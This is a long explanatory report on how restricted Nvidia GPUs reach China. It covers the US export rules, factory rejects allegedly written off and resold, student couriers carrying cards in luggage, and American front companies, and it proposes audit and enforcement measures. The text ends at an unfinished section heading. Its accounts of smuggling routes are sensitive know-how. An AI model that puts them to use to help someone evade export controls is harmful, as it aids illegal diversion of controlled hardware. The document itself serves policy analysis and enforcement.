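# How restricted AI chips are smuggled to China: false defect claims, couriers, front companies and resellers

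## Which chips are restricted and how they reach a buyer

AI chip smuggling to China is the supply of advanced American-designed processors to Chinese buyers without the export licence that US law requires. The processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which made them useful first for video game graphics and later for training and running AI models. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has required a licence to send the most powerful GPUs to China. The official aim is to deny China computing power that could help with nuclear weapons, military modernisation, intelligence and surveillance (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Many chips have still reached China, though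 estimates of the total differ widely.

### Cards, servers and racks

The size of the hardware largely determines which routes a smuggler can use. A GPU is a piece of silicon a few centimetres across, but buyers normally get it mounted on a larger piece of hardware. The smallest common form is a card, which carries one GPU with its memory and a cooler, weighs between one and a little over two kilograms, and plugs into an ordinary computer. Nvidia markets its RTX 4090 card and the card's successor, the RTX 5090, to gamers, but both are fast enough at AI work to fall under the controls.

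The other models that recur in smuggling cases are data-centre GPUs. The A100 dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022, and the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. All three come either as cards or as modules for a baseboard, a circuit board that joins up to eight GPUs so that they can exchange data quickly. The B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, which Nvidia calls Blackwell, and go mainly into baseboards and larger systems. (The H100 and H200 are the Hopper generation; the newest is Rubin.)

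A server is the complete computer around the baseboard, with ordinary processors, fans, power supplies and a steel case. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. The largest Blackwell systems fill a rack, a cabinet taller than a person. One, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 GPUs and weighs about 1.4 tonnes.

Nvidia publishes no price list for its data-centre products, so the best guide to prices is contracts and court papers. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the Washington research group C4ADS, counts at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026 for about $1.7 million, or some $30,000 each. In one American criminal case that Gerut covers, prosecutors allege an order in October 2023 for 750 servers at $170 million, or about $227,000 a server, though only 600 of them held chips that needed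 a licence.

By the end of October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes these figures to one unnamed person.

A $900,000 server that weighs 130 kilograms is worth about $7,000 a kilogram. Air freight adds little to that price, so the weight matters mainly because it makes the server harder to hide. A traveller can carry a card in a suitcase, but a server needs a crate, a carrier and shipping papers that name somebody.

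Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made light of top-end smuggling by saying that nobody can fit one of the big Blackwell systems in a pocket. Steve Burke, who edits the hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus and made a long documentary about the trade, replied in a 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that such a system does fit in a crate, which a firm can ship from Taiwan. Burke seems clearly right on this narrow point, since the systems are too big for a suitcase but their size does little to hinder anyone who can arrange ordinary freight.

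### The controls from October 2022 to January 2026

In August 2022 the US government announced that Nvidia would need licences to send the A100 and H100 to China, and BIS issued the general rule on 7 October. The rule required a licence for chips that roughly matched or exceeded the A100 in both computing speed and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which GPUs pass data to one another). Nvidia therefore made versions with slower interconnects, the A800 and H800, and sold them lawfully in China.

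Grunewald and Aird wrote *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023) while that gap was still open. They expected the incentive to smuggle to grow, because a fixed threshold caps the performance of chips legally available in China while the best chips on the world market keep improving.

BIS closed the gap in October 2023. The revised thresholds covered the A800, H800 and RTX 4090, and have since covered Blackwell products. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The requirement now also applies to any company, wherever it operates, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

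Nvidia next built the H20 to fit within the 2023 limits, with fast memory but much less computing speed than an H100. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. The US government began granting H20 licences in August 2025, but by then the Chinese government was restricting the licensed sales, and Nvidia never sold the stock, according to its report for the quarter that ended in July (Nvidia, 2026).

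The last change in this sequence took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reviewed applications for chips of this class under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refused them unless there was a special reason to approve. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings. The first is a "total processing performance" of 21,000. This is roughly the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs just under 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800, while the figure for a B200 is about 36,000. The second ceiling is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the H200 has 4,800.

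The conditions are heavy. An applicant has to show that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders as a result;
- exports of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- the buyer is not a military user and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment before it leaves.

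Because of the laboratory condition, the chips have to go from Asia to the United States before they can go to China, and Nvidia pays a 25% US import tariff on them.

As of early December 2026, Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred. US policy still allows licensed sales of the H200 and H20 to vetted Chinese firms, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The A100, the H100 and the RTX 4090 also score below the January ceilings, so an exporter could in principle apply for a licence to ship them, but shipping them without one is still illegal, as it was in 2023.

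In practice, Chinese buyers again have almost no legal way to get data-centre chips above the thresholds. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that the company no longer ships them, and gave no reason. On 16 November BIS had tightened its licence rules again, mainly against overseas data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies.

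### Resale abroad and import into China

US export law applies to a controlled chip even if it has left the United States or was never there. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government authority over exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers between users within a foreign country. A GPU made in Taiwan is still subject to these rules because the factory relies on American technology. So a Malaysian company that lawfully buys a rack of H100 servers and resells them to Shanghai without a US licence breaks US law, even if no American takes part in the resale. Transferring them to a Chinese-owned company inside Malaysia can break it too.

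The January 2026 relaxation does not help such a reseller, because case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for re-exports to China, so it could license an H200 shipped from California but would almost certainly refuse a licence for the same chip shipped from Kuala Lumpur.

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were outside the country groups that BIS listed in 2023, so a buyer there with no Chinese parent could take delivery without a licence. The offence came only when the goods were shipped on to China, and by then the American seller could no longer see them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences for data-centre GPUs almost worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

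China has no equivalent law against importing these chips. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, thinks this is why dealers agreed to talk to Burke on camera. One dealer did not know which models Washington had banned and was puzzled that a card he could see on open sale was one of them. Public institutions are also fairly open about their purchases. C4ADS counted purchases listed in Chinese government procurement documents, one of which records four A100s for a state telecommunications institute.

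Chinese customs officers had long let the chips in if the importer paid the duties, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* of October 2025. They then began to stop the H20 and another model that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. One of the newspaper's sources said the checks had since widened to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones.

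In January 2026, Chinese customs agents were told not to admit the H200, according to Reuters' sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. Beijing relented slightly in August, when the first H200s entered under Chinese import licences. The United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

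Beijing's restrictions are meant to push Chinese firms towards Chinese chips. They have little to do with helping Washington, and US investigators still cannot count on the Chinese authorities to act against a buyer. Because of them, some H200s now enter China by indirect routes to get round Beijing's rules as well as, or instead of, America's.

Two of CNA's sources said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in Nvidia's accounts, which would work out to $4,000 a chip, far below any price on record. Either the count is too high or much of the stock is not in that revenue figure. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips already needed a licence to be shipped there.

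### From TSMC to the data centre

Nvidia owns no chip factories. To make the H200, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) etches many copies of Nvidia's design onto a disc of silicon in Taiwan. Packaging then bonds each finished chip to stacks of memory from suppliers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Contract manufacturers assemble and test the product; Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. Up to this point, every company handling the chip works to Nvidia's order.

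Many of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations) and distributors, rather than the chips' end users. A server maker such as Supermicro fits eight GPUs into a machine that it sells under its own name, either directly to a data-centre operator or to a distributor or reseller, who sells it on. Freight forwarders and warehouses hold the goods between sales without owning them. The data-centre operator may rent the computing power to customers who never handle the hardware.

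Nvidia loses physical control of the chips at the first of these sales and from then on relies on what its customers tell it. The number of later sales depends on the size of the order. According to Grunewald and Aird, a smuggler can place very large orders directly with Nvidia or a server maker, but these sellers look harder at the buyer. Distributors check less and sell fewer chips at a time, so a smuggler who uses them has to buy from many.

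A smuggled GPU may go from factory to buyer without entering the United States, where customs officers could inspect it. Chinese companies make most of the circuit boards, coolers and small components. Burke, a guest on ChinaTalk, was certain that factories in China assemble RTX 5090 cards, though he was less sure about the largest Blackwell systems. Nvidia also stores and distributes a substantial part of its products from Hong Kong. A licensed H200, by contrast, has to pass through an American laboratory.

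Burke saw what looked like a case of this in Taiwan. A testing firm there had Blackwell systems in a room, and when he asked where they were going, he was told that a company in China had hired the firm and would get them after testing. The firm did not let him film, so the story rests on his word. He also pointed to a leak earlier in the supply chain, at the assembly line. A board that fails inspection in a Chinese factory goes into a bin, and he could not establish what happens to it after that.

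## Working chips written off as defective

The factory bin that Burke could not account for would be the start of the shortest smuggling route into China. A GPU enters the country lawfully for assembly, someone at the factory records the finished board as scrap, and the board is sold inside China. Nobody has to buy it abroad, invent an end user or smuggle it through customs. The evidence for this route is thin, and nearly all of it comes from Burke's outlet.

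### How a scrapped board could reach a buyer

Machines on an assembly line place thousands of small components on a circuit board, usually adding the GPU last because it costs the most. Workers then fit the heat sink, and the factory inspects and tests the board. Some boards fail because a component is the wrong way round, a memory chip is faulty, or a link that carries data to neighbouring GPUs doesn't work.

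The GPU on such a board may still work. Burke told ChinaTalk that when a graphics card fails in use, the cause is usually a component worth a few cents and hardly ever the GPU. Something similar is probably true of many factory rejects.

Burke learned on a factory tour that a card maker can claim a refund if its supplier sent a bad chip, but bears the cost itself if its own production line ruined the board. In both cases, the card maker stops counting the board as saleable. If nobody destroys it, an insider can sell it whole to a buyer who does not mind the defect, or a workshop can move the GPU and its memory to a new board.

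A working board falsely reported as defective would follow the same path. Smugglers could move more chips this way, since genuine failures are rare. Burke says the assembly mistakes he described almost never happen because the lines are so automated. But a factory whose failure rate suddenly rose would have to explain the rise to whoever owned the chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that a factory assembles 100,000 data-centre GPUs a year and scraps 1% of them. If every scrapped chip went to a Chinese buyer at $30,000, the trade would total 1,000 chips and $30 million a year. US prosecutors allege that a single scheme, in which a co-founder of Supermicro used a sham company in Southeast Asia, involved $2.5 billion of servers. He has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Scrapped chips would have to be diverted from many factories, or at implausible rates, to reach a similar scale.

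Factories may not need to claim a defect to divert consumer cards. Nvidia sells the GPUs for its gaming cards to partner companies, which have cards made under their own brands. According to Burke, Nvidia tracks the GPUs it sells to a partner but not necessarily the finished cards. A factory willing to risk its business with Nvidia could sell some RTX 5090s inside China. One parts dealer in Shenzhen told Burke that the cards were easy to get because local factories supplied them.

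### What Gamers Nexus saw and what it inferred

Gamers Nexus released its documentary *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* in August 2025. Burke and a camera operator had spent three weeks in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Huizhou, Zhengzhou, Taipei and Kaohsiung. They found their first dealers by messaging people who advertised banned GPUs on the trading site Alibaba, and each contact led them to others. They filmed two university researchers, several dealers, a cooling-hardware reviewer, a repair shop and a card factory, with an interpreter for some conversations. The film also covers couriers, including a buyer in the United States who sends cards to China.

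Burke wired $3,289 to a trading company in Shenzhen and collected an RTX 5090 from its office, paying a little more than the card's average price in American shops at the time. The purchase proves that a controlled card was on sale, but it is not evidence that working cards were being written off as scrap. The seller had told Burke that the latest batch was coming through its Hong Kong warehouse, which, if anything, suggests that the card did not come from a mainland factory's scrap.

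The only physical object in the film that may have come from such a bin belongs to the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Vinci Chow, a senior lecturer in economics there, builds his department's AI servers, which hold about 30 A100-class GPUs. He showed Burke an A100 that somebody had converted from a baseboard module into a plug-in card. Its casing matched that of Nvidia's official card, but the server's software still identified it as a module. Chow said one of the department's converted A100s has a dead link. He guessed that it had failed quality control and that somebody had then built a card out of it. It cost less than a sound one, and the fault doesn't affect a GPU that works alone.

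Chow presented this only as a guess, and other explanations fit the card equally well. The module could have come from a used server, and whoever converted it could have broken the link. China has a trade in second-hand data-centre GPUs. Industry sources in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* describe a surge in A100s and H100s that workshops strip and rebuild, though that surge came well after Chow's purchase. Chinese sellers have also listed non-standard A100s on eBay for $18,000 or more. Tom's Hardware could not establish whether these were engineering samples (trial units that a chipmaker does not sell) or a special order for a customer.

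Even if Chow is right about the card's origin, it may have leaked from the factory as a reject before the export ban. He said that the department bought its A100s for less than $10,000 each. He first placed the purchase just before the ban, then corrected himself to just before the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when the controls on the A100 were only a few months old. A board that a factory rejected in 2021 or early 2022 was not yet controlled, so anyone could sell it in China at that time without breaking US export rules.

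A factory also told Burke directly that Nvidia's rejects sometimes stay in China, where somebody salvages the GPU and memory. He did not name the factory or show it on screen, and he gave no models, dates or quantities. The claim concerns real rejects, so it does not support the idea that factories falsely report working chips as defective. Gamers Nexus promoted the film by contrasting its on-camera experts with the anonymous sources of bigger publications, but the film relies on an anonymous source for this claim.

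Other scenes make salvage plausible but do not show it. Technicians at the Zhengzhou repair shop moved the GPU from a much-repaired RTX 4090 to a new board with twice the memory and had it running in about two hours. At Yeston, a Chinese card maker, Burke heard that there is very little oversight of rejects. But Yeston does not make RTX 5090s, and Burke describes the factories that build Nvidia's server hardware as tightly controlled. What he heard at Yeston is therefore weak evidence of how rejected A100s and their successors are handled.

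The dealers had all heard of theft from the production line and reuse of rejects, but Burke concedes that none of them knew for sure how the GPUs moved. By the end of the film he still lists real and false factory defects among the common methods. On ChinaTalk he made a weaker claim, that the university's accelerator appeared to contain parts from defective units or spares. The evidence supports only the weaker claim.

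The film is still good evidence that controlled cards are on open sale in China and that local workshops can rebuild them. YouTube took it down in August 2025, but only because Bloomberg had filed a copyright claim over a clip of President Trump, according to Notebookcheck's *Gamers Nexus YouTube channel at risk after Nvidia AI GPU smuggling video*. Gamers Nexus' follow-up video, *YouTube's Systematic Punishment*, reported that the film was back ten business days after YouTube accepted the outlet's objection. The Online Journalism Awards made the film a finalist for technology reporting by a small newsroom. Burke has an old quarrel with Nvidia over product reviews, and the film calls the company greedy and manipulative. This is more a reason to discount his views on what Nvidia knows than to doubt what he filmed.

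### The absence of any case

No known indictment, audit or company statement accuses a factory of reporting working AI chips as defective. The American prosecutions mostly involve sham buyers. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in August 2026, but PBS reports that the case concerns complete servers.

Nvidia long played down smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and pointed to the sales that follow Nvidia's own. Those sales come after assembly, the stage at which a false defect report would occur.

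The lack of cases is probably only weak evidence that this channel isn't used. American investigators usually need something within their reach, such as an order to a US company, a payment through a US bank or an export form. A board that passes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese buyer need not produce any of these. However, false write-offs would cost Nvidia or its manufacturers money, so these companies have a reason to look for them, though they could deal with a theft privately without the public hearing of it.

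### Cards without their GPUs

In a related trade, workshops in China buy new RTX 5090s, remove the GPU and memory, and mount them on slimmer cards that fit closely together in a server. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* (October 2026) describes footage of these production lines and guesses that the workshops together convert thousands of cards a day. Each conversion leaves behind a cooler and a stripped board.

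Some of these shells may return to the market as complete cards. Khan (2025) reports in *User Receives MSI RTX 5090 With GPU And VRAM Chips Torn Off* that a Reddit user said Amazon's French site had sold him one. Khan suggested that the card might have passed through a Chinese workshop. An update to the article cast doubt on the buyer's story because the price was too low for a new card and the photographs were inconsistent.

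If someone returned an empty card to a shop as faulty, the shop's records would show a returned GPU that was actually running in a Chinese server. The false defect claim would then come from a customer instead of a factory. The trade press has only suggested that this happens, and neither article traces any board from a workshop to a buyer.

### US permission to assemble chips in China

Controlled chips can legally be in a Chinese factory because BIS made an exception for manufacturing. Its October 2022 rule included a Temporary General License, which companies could use without applying for their own licence. BIS (2022) said the licence was meant to limit short-term damage to the supply chain, and confined it to specific manufacturing work in China on goods destined for use elsewhere. The first version ran until April 2023. The law firm BakerHostetler noted that companies could not use it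 to supply customers in China when they knew of a prohibited use or user.

BIS later revised and extended the permission. *Revision BIS License Type C65* (2024), an official notice to exporters, lists the activities it then covered: integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution. Companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries could not use it. Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturers Hon Hai and Wistron would meet that condition. For the most powerful chips, the permission ran until 31 December 2025, and BIS's *Part 736* gives a matching end date for the underlying paragraphs. Since then, anyone assembling such chips in China has needed either a renewal of the general permission or an individual licence.

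The 2024 notice does not mention scrap. Read naturally, it lets a factory test a board and find it faulty, but not sell it locally. A rejected board with a working GPU still carries a controlled chip, and passing it to a Chinese buyer is a transfer that needs its own licence. The leak Burke suspects would therefore break US law if the chip was controlled at the time, but the notice does not require anyone to count or destroy rejected boards.

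The notice's one reporting duty is that a company using the permission must enter the code C65 in its electronic export filing with the US government. That filing covers goods that leave the United States, so a GPU shipped from Taiwan straight to a factory in China would not normally appear in it.

### Checking a factory's scrap

Totals alone would not expose a false write-off. If a factory receives 10,000 GPUs, ships 9,900 boards and reports 100 GPUs as scrap, its totals add up whether it crushed those 100 or sold them. An auditor would need the serial number of every GPU received, and would have to match each one to a finished board, stock still on site or the scrap list.

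Someone from outside the factory would then have to check the numbers and watch the destruction. They would need to see the GPU itself destroyed, since a workshop can move it to another board and sell it again. At $30,000 each, those hundred GPUs are worth $3 million, far more than it would cost to send a witness.

Nvidia or the company that assembles the boards would have to keep the record, because no American customs officer sees the goods and BIS has no power to enter a Chinese factory. BIS could make such a record a condition of any permission to assemble controlled chips in China. Alternatively, it could require that rejects go back to Taiwan for destruction. The shipment could then be counted at both ends, and no witness would be needed in China.

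Serial numbers could also reveal a leak if a GPU on the scrap list later turned up in a working machine. Burke assumes that Nvidia would eventually notice, but suspects that it may choose not to. Chow's A100 would be an easy first test. If the card still has a readable serial number, Nvidia could check whether it ever wrote that GPU off, and whether it did so before or after the export controls began. The film does not mention any such check.

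## Chips carried by students and other travellers

Travellers also carry chips to China in their luggage, which requires no inside help at a factory. In the chain that Gamers Nexus reconstructed, a buyer in the United States collects gaming cards from shops and private sellers. A student or other traveller takes one or two home, and a dealer in Hong Kong or Shenzhen buys and resells them. The Chinese phrase for this trade is "ants moving house", because each person carries only a little.

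Buyers and dealers describe their own business in the film, but nobody in it carries a card across a border or admits to having done so. Its evidence about couriers is hearsay. Vinci Chow, the Hong Kong lecturer with the converted A100, said he had heard of students who buy a card at Best Buy, an American electronics chain, and fly straight back with it. The best account from a courier is a year older than the film and concerns more valuable chips.

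### Six chips from Singapore

The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network*, published in July 2024, describes a 26-year-old Chinese student in Singapore who flew home for a holiday in autumn 2023 with six Nvidia chips packed among his clothes and shoes. A college acquaintance had asked him to take them. Each was about the size of a Nintendo Switch, and nobody at the airport stopped him. He received $100 a chip on arrival and said he would do it again.

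The chips came from a Singapore broker whom other traders call "Brother Jiang". He told the newspaper that he gets hardware through contacts at distributors and system integrators in Southeast Asia. Individuals carry some of it, and for the rest he helps with customs papers and shipping companies. Jiang's clients include AI companies, research institutions and resellers, but the article does not name the final buyer of the student's six chips.

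The courier was paid very little compared with what the chips were worth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research group's estimate of how much computing power smugglers have moved, counts the six chips as A100s. Resellers in China were asking about $22,500 for an A100 in mid-2024, when the usual price elsewhere was around $10,000. At those prices, six would have sold for $135,000, or $75,000 above their usual cost, and the student got less than 1% of that difference. Even after paying for his flight, the organiser would have kept most of it. The incentive has probably grown. In October 2026, sellers in China were asking prices for H200 servers that work out to more than $110,000 a GPU, though a GPU sold on its own might fetch less.

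Lawyers told The Wall Street Journal that the student broke no Singaporean law, because Singapore did not restrict the export of such chips. US law still required a licence to take them to China. The story relies on the student's account, and the newspaper does not report that Jiang confirmed this trip. But its reporters interviewed both men and checked the wider trade with Chinese buyers and against transaction records and customs filings, so there is little reason to doubt it. It is much harder to say how many other students have done the same.

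### Gaming cards bought in the United States

Shops don't sell A100s, so the student's trip needed a broker with contacts among distributors. Gaming cards can be bought from private owners. Gamers Nexus found a Chinese citizen living in the United States, called "the plug" in its film, who drives around the country buying used RTX 4090s. He finds sellers through Facebook Marketplace and similar sites, pays a flat $2,000 for any model, and tests the cards on a battery-powered rig in the boot of his Toyota Prius. If an owner will only sell a whole computer, he buys it, takes out the card and resells the rest.

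He told the outlet that he makes just under $300 a card before paying for petrol and hotels. A buyer in Hong Kong had recently cheated him of $5,500, which is the profit on 18 or 19 cards. A viewer met him in Arizona, but the film-makers only exchanged text messages with him. His account is plausible, partly because it reflects badly on him.

However, he was not carrying the cards himself. He said he had found ways to get them into China but was considering taking them in his luggage instead. At $300 a card, two cards would not cover a flight across the Pacific, so hand-carrying makes sense mainly for people who are flying anyway. This may be why students appear so often in these accounts.

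The same man said he would lose money on the newer RTX 5090 because oversupply was pushing down prices in China so fast. In a Hong Kong shopping centre, Burke and Chow found the cheapest 5090 at about $3,060, roughly the American average, while another shop was selling Nvidia's own edition for $4,600. Chow suggested that a courier could double their money, but that would require buying near the list price and selling at the top of that range. A shop assistant said the store's cards usually came from Australia and Taiwan, so Hong Kong's retail supply need not depend on American shoppers. These prices date from mid-2025 and may have changed now that workshops strip 5090s in large numbers.

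An American can normally sell a used card to a stranger legally, but exporting it to China without a licence is an offence. After a round of arrests in December 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson quoted in *2 Men Arrested for Smuggling Nvidia Chips into China* said that sales of older products on the secondary market are "subject to strict security and review". That may be true of data-centre hardware that a business resells, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a sale between two strangers in a car park, in which Nvidia has no part. The spokesperson also said that millions of controlled GPUs are in use in businesses, homes and schools.

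### What customs officers found on travellers

In 2025 Anthropic, an AI company that favours stricter export controls, wrote that smugglers had moved chips in false pregnancy bellies and alongside live lobsters. Nvidia called these stories "tall tales". Gamers Nexus then found the customs records and concluded that Anthropic was right. The seizures did happen, but the seized goods were not AI accelerators.

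In 2022 Chinese officers stopped a woman wearing a false belly on her way from Macau to the mainland city of Zhuhai. Mayersen's *Woman tries to enter China with over 200 Intel CPUs* reports that she had 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under her dress. The processors were CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run an ordinary computer. In June 2021 Hong Kong officers found 256 CPUs strapped to a driver's ribs and calves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Shortage Leads to $123,000 CPU Smuggling Bust in Hong Kong*. A desktop CPU weighs a few tens of grams, so one person can wear hundreds, but graphics cards are far too heavy for that.

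Hong Kong Customs (2023) stopped a car at the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau and found about 280 kilograms of lobsters in the boot, along with 70 graphics cards. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* identified the cards as Quadro K2200s, a workstation model from 2014 that sold for about $160. All 70 would have cost about $11,000, less than one A100 on the Chinese market.

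Later seizures involved hardware somewhat closer to AI chips. In June 2024 Hong Kong officers found 596 server CPUs in the false compartments of a Mercedes bound for the mainland. An investigator told the South China Morning Post that these processors support AI and cloud services, and that processors this powerful are rare in smuggling cases. He estimated that the smugglers could have evaded about HK$3 million (some $380,000) in tax. Hong Kong is a free port and the mainland taxes imports, so smugglers have a reason to hide processors whether or not the US restricts them. In November 2025 the Hong Kong government announced a similar seizure of 1,386 CPUs and 1,700 solid-state drives.

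None of this is good evidence for or against couriers carrying AI chips, because the officers were looking for undeclared goods, not enforcing American export law. They could easily have let through a card that looked like a traveller's own. Chow made the same point about airport checks, where an officer would have to open the bag, know that the model was restricted, and care about the restriction.

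### How many trips a cluster would take

In most accounts, a traveller carries one or two cards, but the Singapore student carried six. The table shows how many trips travellers would need to make to supply clusters of two sizes (a cluster is a group of GPUs that work together) if every card arrived.

| Cards per trip | Trips for 1,000 GPUs | Trips for 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
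| 2 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 167 | 1,667 |

At two cards a trip, filling a 1,000-card cluster within a year would take about ten trips a week, and filling a 10,000-card cluster would take about fourteen a day. If each student flew home twice a year, the organiser would need 250 students for the first and 2,500 for the second.

The organiser would find it harder to recruit couriers than to pay them. At the Singapore student's rate of $100 a chip, couriers for 10,000 GPUs would cost $1 million, while the chips would cost $250 million at $25,000 each. Finding 250 students who all keep quiet would be difficult, and finding 2,500 seems close to impossible. The organiser would also need distributors willing to sell thousands of loose cards. Jiang told The Wall Street Journal that he avoids big orders because they would be "too conspicuous".

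A buyer who collected 1,000 separate cards would have a poor cluster for training large models, because the cards lack the fast links of a baseboard. But airlines commonly refuse any bag over 32 kilograms, about a quarter of the weight of an eight-GPU server, so servers and full racks have to go as freight. Chow said this was why almost all the suppliers he dealt with recommend single cards. They were fairly confident of honouring a warranty on a card, because they could swap it for another, but for a baseboard system they would promise a warranty on paper without being able to guarantee repairs.

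Single cards are enough for a university department like Chow's, and he thinks most researchers want only one or two. He says his department obtained its own legally. Some suppliers keep perhaps a dozen cards in stock and order more when a buyer leaves a deposit. A linguistics researcher at the same university said he could put up with a slow card, since an experiment would just take two or three days instead of one, but a model too big for the card's memory would not run at all. A few cards with plenty of memory are therefore useful to him even if they are old. Start-ups that adapt existing models have much the same needs.

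Hand-carrying chips has its limits, though. Chow said that running R1, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would use about half of his department's computing capacity. Another Hong Kong university had bought a cluster of 400 H800s just before export controls covered that chip, and he did not think anyone there could make the same purchase now. He may be too pessimistic about Chinese buyers in general, since whole servers do reach the mainland as freight, but he is surely right about hand-carried cards.

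Suppliers suggested to Chow that customers who needed a baseboard system install it in Southeast Asia and use it remotely. Some companies have flown their data to chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* describes Chinese engineers who went to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives and trained models on rented Nvidia servers. They came home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the models' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A company that needs thousands of GPUs gains far more from a suitcase of data than from one of chips. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025).

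### Stopping couriers or finding organisers

No prosecution is known of a traveller who carried AI chips to China in luggage. The American cases concern people who allegedly organised shipments, often through companies:

- In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of ALX Solutions, a California company, with illegally exporting H100s and also RTX 4090s, the card that the American buyer in the film collects (Freifeld, in *2 Charged with $10s of Millions Worth of Nvidia Chips to China*).
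- In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. The complaint alleges that his co-conspirators obtained Nvidia GPUs through straw purchasers, people who buy on someone else's behalf.
- In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, another California company owner, over $300 million of servers (The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*).

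One of Lui's alleged orders was for 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. If each server held eight GPUs, as seems likely from the price, a courier carrying two cards at a time would need 108 trips to move the same number.

Prosecutors have good reasons not to pursue couriers. A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act requires proof that the person acted wilfully, and a student with one gaming card can say it was for playing games. The Singapore student never needed to enter the United States. The six-chip case is also small compared with others Epoch AI lists, which include alleged company cases of up to about 80,000 chips.

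Searching luggage at random would be an expensive way to find such chips. If one in 10,000 passengers flying to China carried two controlled cards, and each search took ten minutes, officers would spend about 1,670 hours to find two cards. At $50 an hour, each card would cost around $42,000 to find, or 21 times what the buyer in the film pays for an RTX 4090. Nobody knows the true share of passengers carrying cards, but it would have to be many times higher before the searches were worthwhile on their own.

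A stopped courier can give officers a lead on the organiser. If officers caught 1% of trips, an organiser who sent 1,000 cards on 500 trips would lose only about ten cards, but officers would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one courier. Each courier knows who handed over the chips and who paid, so officers would learn more by asking about that than by seizing the cards and sending the traveller home.

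Organisers also leave evidence outside airports. Investigators in the ALX case followed more than 20 shipments and a series of payments, as Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese nationals arrested in the U.S. over GPU smuggling* reports. The American buyer of RTX 4090s advertises in public, and a viewer of a YouTube channel found him. The search can be even narrower for data-centre cards, because a broker like Jiang has to get them from a distributor or system integrator. Those firms know which customers keep asking for cards without servers to put them in.

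## Front companies that buy inside the United States

A small American company can order more chips in one purchase than hundreds of couriers could carry. A customer in China sends money to a front company, which hides the real customer by ordering GPUs in its own name from an American distributor or server maker, as if for itself or another lawful buyer. The front company then ships the GPUs abroad without an export licence.

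Licensing applies to exports, so a distributor in Alabama can sell 200 data-centre GPUs to a company in Florida without telling BIS, and no official reviews the sale. Only the distributor is in a position to ask why the company wants them, and it makes money if the sale goes ahead.

Sellers run a legal risk. The Export Control Reform Act makes it unlawful to cause a violation or conspire to commit one, as a BIS agent explains in an affidavit published by the Justice Department. BIS's rules also treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. But prosecutors have to show what the seller knew, and they may have little evidence if the seller asked no questions.

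### Janford Realtor in Tampa

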